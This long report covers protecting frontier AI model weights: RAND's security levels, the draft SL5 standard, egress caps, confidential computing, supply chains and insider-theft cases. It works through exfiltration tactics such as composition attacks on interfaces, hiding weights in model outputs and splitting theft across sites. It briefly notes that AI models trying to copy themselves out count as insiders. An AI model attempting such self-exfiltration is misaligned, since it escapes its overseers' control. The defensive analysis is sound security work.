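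A more basic limitation is that all the scores describe attacks on a company with roughly SL1 protection. They help show what a company needs to defend against, but they don't measure how well the defences work. No similar table gives the chance that an OC3 attacker would succeed against a company with every SL3 measure in place. The claim that SL3 would probably stop such an attacker is based on the experts' overall impression.

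The scores also reflect conditions in early 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change quickly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. Other vectors may change quickly too. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000, which the entire budget of an OC1 operation would cover. If such tools become common, the estimates for amateurs and lone professionals will probably go out of date first.

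### One scale for many attackers

Attackers differ in skill, money, access, patience and willingness to use violence, and RAND combines all of this into one number. This simplification works worst at OC3, which covers both a gang of ten professional hackers and a senior researcher with a grudge. The researcher has access that the gang lacks, but few of its tools. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. Because SL3 includes both sets of measures, a company worried only about its own staff would pay for some it doesn't need.

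The report is also inconsistent about which attacker the scores describe. A note under the table refers to an arbitrary member of the class, while a box in the same chapter refers to the member best at each particular attack. At OC3 these could be very different people. If the box is right, the OC3 column describes a composite attacker with a syndicate's ability to bribe and an insider's access, and there may be no real attacker as capable as the column suggests.

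The same intelligence service can also pose a different kind of threat to two companies with identical defences, depending on where they are. RAND assumes that a foreign state is trying to take the weights without anyone noticing. A company will have a much harder time than the scores suggest if the government of the country it operates in is willing to use its powers against it.

### Levels as a checklist

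RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a company may reach the same goal by other means, although listing measures under numbered levels can encourage people to treat them as a checklist. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted the levels to research know-how for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They called their version descriptive rather than prescriptive and declined to rank the measures within a level.

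Treating a security level as a checklist is risky because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company carries out every SL3 measure except that a researcher has left an extra copy of the weights on a badly protected server. RAND scores attacks through such copies at 3 for OC3 and 5 for OC4. Those scores already allow for the possibility that the target has no such copy, so the attacker's odds are presumably better when one exists. A criminal group could take the weights without meeting most of the company's defences, and spending more on guards or software elsewhere would not help.

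A company that follows a list can also mistake carrying out a policy for being secure. A critic in one online discussion argued that formal documents about security levels tend to encourage this mistake, and that even perfect enforcement is no use if nobody can write a perfect policy. An "insider threat programme" could be a trained team with the authority to act, or just an annual presentation. An outside team that tries to steal the weights will reveal more about which one a company has than a completed checklist will, and RAND's higher levels require such tests.

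### Why policymakers wanted a scale

According to RAND, general security frameworks, the best known of which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had been moving away from predefined levels and asking each organisation to work out its own requirements. This approach suits organisations with different needs, such as retailers and hospitals. Standards for narrower fields, such as industrial control systems or cryptographic hardware, can be more specific because the systems they cover have more in common. RAND treated frontier models as one of these narrower fields.

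An organisation can reasonably set its own security requirements if it bears the losses, as a retailer mostly does when it underestimates thieves. If the theft of a model could harm people who have no say in the company's decisions, those people have an interest in whether its security team is preparing for the right attackers. RAND worried that one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have consequences far beyond the company. Officials can't easily detect such a view if every company describes its security in its own terms.

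A shared scale lets regulators ask specific questions about a company's security. If a company says it meets SL2, a regulator can look up that SL2 doesn't cover insiders and ask what the company does about them. A claim of "industry-leading" security tells the regulator almost nothing. RAND called the scale a "shared language" between developers and policymakers. It was also useful to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frontier safety policies in 2023, but according to RAND, such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

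This account of the need comes from RAND, which had an interest in making the case. There is some sign that the vocabulary caught on, at least among specialists. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force explained the levels briefly and said most people had probably read the report by then.

RAND left companies and governments to decide which security level a given model needs, because the decision depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether people can already get them elsewhere.

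## Defending weights against states in the data centre

A processor can't run a model without reading its weights, so a company has to protect them from foreign intelligence services while keeping them in daily use. The main defences reduce the number of places where the weights exist, restrict who and what can reach them, or slow any attempt to copy them out. All of these defences have known weak points, so RAND's higher security levels call for several independent layers.

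### Copies, interfaces and approvals

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights, because each copy adds a machine that an attacker can break into and the security team has to watch. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. She expected companies to move those weights back into data centres.

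A company can't keep only one copy of a model's weights, though, because long training runs save checkpoints. These are snapshots of the partly trained model, kept so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, says that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards include too little about protecting checkpoints.

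Serving customers also multiplies the copies of the weights. If eight processors can hold a model the size of Kimi K3, a company serving it on 80,000 processors has 10,000 copies in memory. Encrypting the stored copies helps, but anyone who gets the key can read them all, so the company has to guard the key as carefully as the weights.

A narrow interface is a program that stands between people and the weights and accepts only a short list of requests. A researcher can ask it to answer a prompt or to fine-tune the model on a certain dataset, but can't ask for the weights file. Some researchers need requests that aren't on the list. Someone who studies a model's inner workings, for example, may want to see what individual units compute. But each new kind of request the interface accepts gives an attacker more to try.

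Harmless requests can also add up. Suppose an interface reveals only averages over many weights. A user asks for the average of weights 1 to 100, which is A, and then for the average of weights 1 to 99, which is B. The hundredth weight is

w₁₀₀ = 100A − 99B

and a patient user can work out the others in the same way. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls this sort of thing a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each authorised. It suggests two remedies. The processor could check that operations run only in an approved order, which so far exists as a research design. Or the company could allow only larger, ready-made blocks of computation that it has checked for leaks, which would make its software more complicated.

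Requiring several people to approve an action stops one employee from copying the weights alone. A company can enforce this by splitting the key that decrypts the weights. If the key is 1011 (real keys are much longer), the company picks a random number, such as 0110, and gives it to one employee. A second employee gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two shares the same way recovers the key, but either share alone looks random.

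Two people can still collude, so NIST's general catalogue of security controls suggests rotating the pairs. Habit is probably a more common problem, since someone who approves 30 requests a day may stop reading them. An attacker who controls the approvers' screens could also trick two honest employees into approving something they never saw. And the rule covers only actions that need approval, so it doesn't stop someone who breaks into a server where the weights are already loaded.

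### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data per unit of time can leave the machines holding the weights, and is meant to hold even if all of those measures fail. A model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so a low enough cap might let the answers out while keeping the weights in. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that the cap still works if an attacker controls the computers inside.

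The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate. For weights of 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes:

| Outgoing rate | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 27 minutes |
| 4 megabytes a second | Just under 6 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 23 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | Over 6 years |

A security team is unlikely to notice and stop a theft that takes 27 minutes, but it has a reasonable chance of stopping one that takes 23 days. By the end of a theft that takes six years, the model would have lost most of its commercial value, though an old model can still help someone do harm.

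Bandwidth caps also limit the data a service can send to its customers. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, sends out 4 megabytes a second, or about 350 gigabytes a day. This is realistic, since Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out each day. The service needs four times the bandwidth that the 23-day cap allows, and 400 times what the six-year cap allows.

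A thief can cut every time in the table to a quarter by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, though the model loses some quality. The 23 days then become six. An attacker inside ten data centres that hold the same model could also take a tenth of the file from each. If each centre has its own cap of 10 kilobytes a second, this reduces six years to less than eight months. A company therefore has to limit the combined rate across all its sites, which is easier if it has few of them.

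The discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* focused on the ratio of outputs to weights. Supporters of the idea thought it reasonably likely that the total outflow from a company's most capable model would be comparable in size to its weights, and called this a core assumption. That assumption is badly wrong for the service above, which would send out 63 times its own weights in a year. The trend towards longer reasoning pushes the ratio down, because customers never need to receive many of the tokens the model writes. But companies also like small models because they are cheap to run, which pushes the ratio up, and a smaller file takes less time to steal.

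The company could compress the output by placing a weaker, less valuable model outside the boundary to predict what the stronger one will write, so that only the corrections have to cross. Small experiments with older models got the average below one bit per token, compared with 32 bits for plain text. At one bit, the million-token service would need only 125 kilobytes a second, and stealing 2 terabytes at that rate would take about six months. At a tenth of a bit, an optimistic target, it would take five years.

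An attacker also can't use the whole connection, because customers would notice that their answers were missing. The attacker would have to hide pieces of the weights in normal traffic. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a leak of 128 bytes per user session from a model of 0.64 terabytes. The theft would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion.

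Companies can make it harder to hide stolen weights in a model's outgoing text by checking whether the text is what the model should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this could extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a frontier model.

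A company could also stop serving customers from the protected machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes this approach and allows no connections to outside networks. At four bytes per token, a cap of 10 kilobytes a second then lets through 2,500 tokens a second, which is enough for 500 researchers reading continuously if each reads five tokens a second.

But the standard's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, where most of the output goes to other machines. At 50 tokens a second each, 50 AI agents would use up the entire cap. The standard therefore suggests removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave, combining results, or sending out only a plan that less capable models can carry out. It sets no numerical limit, and says companies will need other controls if the outputs aren't much smaller than the weights.

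Even a perfect cap on network traffic wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. An attacker who can't remove the model may still be able to run it on the owner's processors until someone notices.

### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable. Confidential computing also protects them while they are in use, by decrypting them inside the AI processor. When the processor starts up, it takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software built into it) and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip. A separate computer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both are correct. The processor then decrypts the weights in memory that the surrounding server, called the host, can't read. It encrypts anything it sends back,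 so an intruder who has taken over the host gets only scrambled data.

RAND's experts did not think confidential computing was ready for production in 2024, and current chips still fall short of what SL5 needs, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory, so they don't fully control their own security. Commercial threat models also leave out physical attacks, although a state might well get someone into the building. The standard calls for protection against tampering wherever data are unencrypted, including in the cores that do the arithmetic, and for encryption on the links between chips.

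Guo and Tomlinson warn that when customers share hardware, one may be able to read what the previous customer's job left in a processor's memory if the operator doesn't clear it properly. Better chips won't remove every weakness. The check at start-up confirms which program is running but not that it is safe, so an approved program with a bug could still leak the weights.

AI companies can't add the missing features themselves. A chipmaker has to design them into the chip before sending it to the factory, and developing them takes years. A company that wants better protection in 2028 therefore has to persuade its supplier long before then.

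### Isolated networks and what crosses them

A hacker abroad can't simply log in to an isolated, or air-gapped, network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", which are smaller isolated areas inside a company network that is already cut off from the internet. Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference, run there. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every program must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it runs there.

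A company still has to bring in training data, software and spare parts, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. Under the standard, the company holds outside data in a physically separate area while software checks for poisoned training examples and instructions meant to hijack a model. People then review at least a sample of what the software flags. But the task force admits that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and that developing adequate ones will take research breakthroughs.

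Information can also get out through side channels such as radio signals and power use. The standard adopts the rules for the sealed rooms in which American officials handle intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier shielded against radio signals, visitors pass through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Racks that process the most sensitive weights get a second enclosure that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The task force has not yet decided whether a weaker specification would be enough.

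Most large AI companies have more than one building, so the isolated network has to span several sites. The standard allows encrypted lines between them, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. If a state had a 5 percent chance of defeating each device, and the two shared no flaw, its chance of defeating both would be 0.25 percent. The task force is unsure whether long-distance lines can withstand a state even with both devices. Enclaves at different sites therefore have no direct network link, and large transfers between them travel on encrypted disks.

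### Who makes the hardware

All of these defences run on equipment that someone else built. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses them all. Guo and Tomlinson also point to a small separate computer on each server's motherboard, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the main operating system and can install new firmware, so reinstalling the operating system may not remove an attacker who controls it. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in to such management systems can spread through an entire cluster.

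Buyers can keep a list of all their suppliers, write security requirements into contracts and X-ray critical parts. They can also test a sample of processors before accepting a delivery, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires. Testing a sample will reveal a fault that affects every processor, but will probably miss an alteration to just a few. If an attacker has altered 10 processors out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and the test may not detect the alteration.

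Buying from two suppliers works for encryption devices but is harder for frontier AI processors, because few companies make them. The small number of suppliers also leaves buyers with little bargaining power. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the government map the supply chain down to its shipping routes and perhaps invest in domestic production of the most critical parts. Thiergart said in *Security* that there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls will have to compensate.

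One possible defence is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the data centre. A data centre has far fewer devices on its outgoing lines than processors inside, so a company could afford to inspect each of those devices thoroughly. If they are secure, an attacker with a back door in one of the processors would find it much harder to get the weights out.

### Planning for 2028

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and the ability to vet staff. The task force wants to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company could plausibly switch that quickly only if the shielded building and the right processors already existed, so it would have to spend most of the money before it knew whether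 it needed the protection.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, so it lists only what a company must add or change. Many high-security organisations already use that catalogue. Security practitioners helped shape the draft, and its acknowledgements include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, though the task force says being listed doesn't imply agreement with the whole document. The task force's technical group has grown to about 100 people.

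The standard goes beyond RAND's 2024 report by also protecting research software and the models' inputs and outputs, and by covering sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argued in *Security* that a rival that catches up and no longer needs to steal anything has more reason to sabotage the other side's models, especially once AI does much of the research and a delay of weeks might be decisive. The standard also counts AI models that might try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider. It has no measures specifically for them yet, but many of the defences against states would apply.

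Several open questions could change the whole design. The task force doesn't know whether suitable processors will be available in time, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force asks whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

Training across several sites may be the hardest problem. Machines that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the weights. If they do this every ten seconds, that is 8,640 exchanges a day. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft already connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together in near real time. Under the standard, each enclave has to fit in one facility, and anything above the egress limit has to be moved on disk. The task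 force suggests one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which sites exchange their gradients once a day, but concedes that training across sites may prove infeasible under its rules.

Thiergart also asked in 2025 whether companies could keep offering their models to users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built facility for running finished models at that level. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which physically restrict data to flowing in one direction. It also relies on protocols that engineers have mathematically proved correct. A diode can stop an attacker from sending commands back through the line that carries answers out. It can't by itself distinguish answers from pieces of the weights, so the company still has to monitor or limit what leaves.

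### Government drafts and proposals

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. As part of its response, NIST held an online workshop in July 2026. NIST's agenda (2026) included a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on adapting the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. The task force's ideas have therefore reached the officials who write the standards, but those officials may not adopt them.

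NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson on 27 July, with comments open until 25 September. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, where Tomlinson works, wrote it with NIST's computer security staff. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the draft implements the Action Plan's call. That description is generous, because the draft describes itself as a foundation for later guidelines and companies don't have to follow it.

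The draft uses a gap analysis. It starts from high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies how AI differs. One difference is exposure, since an AI data centre answers requests from many outside users and programs, and its systems may fetch data from elsewhere while they work. Another is that several parties share the data centre. The customer wants to keep data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the building's machines from both.

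Guo and Tomlinson recommend measures such as logging requests and answers, checking every user and device continuously, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions. They mention that some high-security centres can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but don't suggest a rate. They leave the security of the building, the cooling and power systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Unlike RAND, they don't tie their advice to classes of attacker, so a company could follow all of it without knowing which attackers it could keep out.

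The Foundation for American Innovation had similarly found in February that the most widely used security standards work well for the offices and ordinary data centres they were written for, but rest on assumptions that fail in AI training. For instance, they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, while most traffic in a training cluster flows between processors, often too fast for monitoring tools to inspect. The foundation recommends overlays on existing standards, the form the task force chose.

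*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes writing a standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against states. Governments could then require compliance for contracts and exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers. This seems more practical than starting with SL5, because companies can begin the first phase now. The risk is that everyone stops after that phase, and that the parts of SL5 that take longest are left to a later one.

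Someone also has to check that developers comply, and RAND has sketched several options. The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers or authorise developers who want to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members. Companies could also keep regulating themselves, with more intelligence and technical help from the state.

Nevo wants the government to do more than write standards. Like Ladish, he worries that a company will fall behind if it pays for strong security and its competitors don't, and he adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. His essay proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led from the White House, on software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared services. The shared services would include quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using zero-days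 and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't match.

The largest item in Nevo's plan is a full-scale SL5 data centre, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it, and public-private partnerships would run it, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He would first build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous. The pilots look like the best value in the plan, since they would test the technology and provide some protection long before the large facility opened.

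### Security and research speed

Nevo says that developing these tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly right, although the money and engineers could have gone elsewhere. Progress slows when a company uses the tools, because a researcher who used to try a new idea on the model in minutes has to wait for someone to test and sign the code. Thiergart said in *Security* that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would prohibitively reduce AI companies' productivity. She also doubted that engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the data centre.

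To soften this, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network if the buildings meet its rules. It also lets researchers and AI agents experiment with unreviewed code outside the enclaves, in confined environments. This compromise is reasonable for work that doesn't need direct access to the weights, but it does little for the people who train the models or study their internals.

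Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm is also expensive. At about two dollars per processor-hour, a cluster of 100,000 processors costs nearly $5 million a day, so a team needs to be fairly sure that something is wrong before it stops. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this lost computing time as one reason that ordinary responses to a break-in don't suit AI training.

The task force gives no estimate of the overall slowdown, but a rough calculation shows how it affects whether security is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, a theft would erase it, and full security would prevent any theft. If security slows research by a fifth for a year, the developer loses 2.4 months and keeps a lead of 3.6. Without security, and with a chance p of theft, the expected lead is 6 × (1 − p) months, which equals 3.6 when p is 40 percent. If better tools cut the slowdown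 to a twentieth, the developer loses only 0.6 months, and security leaves a larger expected lead once the chance of theft exceeds 10 percent.

These numbers are invented, and no real system would prevent every theft. The calculation also counts only the lead and leaves out the harm that criminals or a hostile state could do with a stolen model, which may be the better reason to pay for security. Still, it suggests that making strong security less annoying to work with could matter as much as making it stronger.

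Keeping fewer copies and moving weights off laptops should take little time away from research, so there is a good case for doing both now. Signed code, two-person rules and single-site training are much more disruptive. They make most sense for a model with dangerous abilities that nobody else has, or one that can do AI research largely by itself. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the first year the task force hopes SL5 will be possible. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that on the default path SL5 will probably come too late for automated researchers.

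## Insider threats

Even a data centre that is very hard to break into can be easy for employees to steal from, because the people who run and improve a model already have authorised access to it. Security practitioners therefore worry about employees at least as much as about hackers. The known cases at AI companies involve trade secrets, recorded meetings and a disputed leak, and no one has shown that weights were taken in any of them.

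### Access already granted

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts with the staff, whereas technologists who wrote about theft tended to picture someone outside the network looking for a flaw, like the attacker in Yudkowsky's password example. The paper defines an insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm. Such a person has legitimate access, knows how the organisation and its security work, and may have authority over others. For example, a senior engineer who wants an exception to a rule can sometimes tell a junior colleague to make one.

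Britain's authority on personnel security used a similar definition for years. In 2023 it began to call everyone who has or once had authorised access an insider, and it now calls the dangerous minority "insider threats". The wider definition seems more useful for protecting weights, because a company can't tell in advance which insiders are dangerous but can limit what anyone can copy.

Defenses against insiders also help against hackers. A hacker who takes over a researcher's account has the same permissions as the researcher and looks the same in the logs. Rules that stop the researcher from copying the weights will stop the hacker too, which is partly why RAND's SL3 covers both criminal groups and insiders. Some defenses only work against outsiders. A physical login key, for example, makes an account much harder to steal but doesn't stop a dishonest owner from misusing it.

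### How outsiders reach employees

Spies can pay employees, threaten them, befriend them or get their own people hired. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint describes how OpenAI trains its staff to expect this. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground and asks an OpenAI employee about work. In another story, spies sent a woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia, then a second woman when he declined, and then a young man. OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

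Bribery has worked at a technology company before. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An extortionist needs a secret or a vulnerable relative to use against the target. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the *Journal* that spies may look for personal secrets as well as technical ones.

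Planting a candidate takes longer, but it has also worked. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to recognise attacks, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. He set off an alarm when he began loading malicious software as soon as his work laptop arrived, and KnowBe4 says he took no data. A more patient agent would have done the job well for a year before trying anything malicious.

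Many insiders act without being recruited. People who change jobs may take files with them, and several technology companies, including Apple and xAI, have filed lawsuits alleging this.

### What companies can do about it

The most reliable control is a short access list, because small doubts about each person's trustworthiness add up, as in Nevo's calculation for 50 employees. A short list also makes the other controls easier to apply, since a company can watch 20 people far more closely than 2,000.

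Monitoring means recording who opens, copies or moves sensitive material and investigating anything unusual. It works best where normal work is predictable. Hardly anyone needs to copy an entire weights file, so an attempt stands out, but misuse of internal documents is harder to spot because researchers read them all day. Monitoring is also unpleasant for employees, and too much of it may create grudges that lead some of them to steal or leak material.

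A reporting channel lets an employee tell the security team about a suspicious approach or a threat. It matters most in extortion, which depends on the victim having nobody safe to tell. An employee who expects to lose her job for admitting to an affair or a debt will probably keep quiet, so the blackmailer can keep pressuring her. For the channel to work, the company has to treat people who report themselves early much better than people it catches.

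Vetting checks a candidate's identity, history, finances and foreign ties. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that detects insider risks, told the *Journal* that employers traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do afterwards, so they can miss a threat that develops later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound, because divorce, debt or a missed promotion can change an employee's situation long after the background check.

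In an integrity test, the company tempts an employee, for example by having an actor offer her money for a file, and sees whether she reports it. Passing one test doesn't prove much, because a person who refuses $10,000 from a stranger might accept $2 million from a friend. The tests may be more useful as a deterrent, since employees who know that some offers are fake are less likely to accept a real one. But employees also learn from the tests that their employer is willing to trick them, which is a real drawback at a company that depends on people sharing ideas.

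### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages contained know-how for building the machines that train and run AI models: Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's account doesn't mention model weights.

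According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During this time, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

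In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

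The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The judge thought the guideline range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities that it tied to the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

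The courts have so far upheld only that Ding, a Google engineer, stole from his employer while building his own business, though people often cite the case as proof that China steals AI secrets through employees. Security teams may find it more worrying how little skill the theft took. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept it up for most of a year. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The argument failed as a defence, but if it is true, Google gave far too many people access.

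### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October and charged him with intercepting oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fired him the same day. He faces up to five years in prison and has pleaded not guilty.

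*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the room and had asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where the executives sat. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag that also held his wallet.

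By late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. They also said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership term sheet, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI thinks somebody installed the recorder around 28 September. If so, most of the September recordings must come from earlier placements of the recorder or from another device.

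Prosecutors also stress his Saudi contacts. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and looked for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. That could be espionage, or he may have been curious as OpenAI's only Saudi employee, who had hosted a round table that the minister attended.

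Alfozan's lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and call him an overly curious tinkerer. One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he is charged with recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. In mid-November, prosecutors conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done either or committed espionage. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so more serious charges may still follow. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for more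 time.

People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, capabilities and dealings with governments, so the recordings may contain algorithmic insights and plans, though not model weights. Limiting access to the weights to a few people would not have protected any of that information, but a routine search of the room worked.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before in which he called the company's security egregiously insufficient to keep foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese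 espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure and disputes his description of its security.

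Without the company's records, outsiders can't determine why Aschenbrenner lost his job. Nobody has charged him with a crime or accused him of taking weights. His case matters here mainly because other employees may believe he was fired for warning the board about spies, which would give them a reason to keep their own suspicions to themselves even if that belief is wrong.

### Jacob Coxon's claim about Chinese spies

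Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. In October he said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no name, document or incident to support the claim. Coxon also says that both companies vet people very little, which would make infiltration easier but isn't evidence that it has happened.

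Someone could reach a figure like his without any inside knowledge. Suppose each company has 2,500 employees and one employee in 800 secretly works for China. The chance that a given company has at least one spy is then

1 − (1 − 1/800)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

and the chance that both do is about 91 percent. If the rate is one in 8,000, the chance that both do falls to about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services is in a good position to know the real rate. The claim is plausible, given how much a state would gain and how fast the companies have hired. But it remains an allegation, and a spy on the payroll may be nowhere near the weights.

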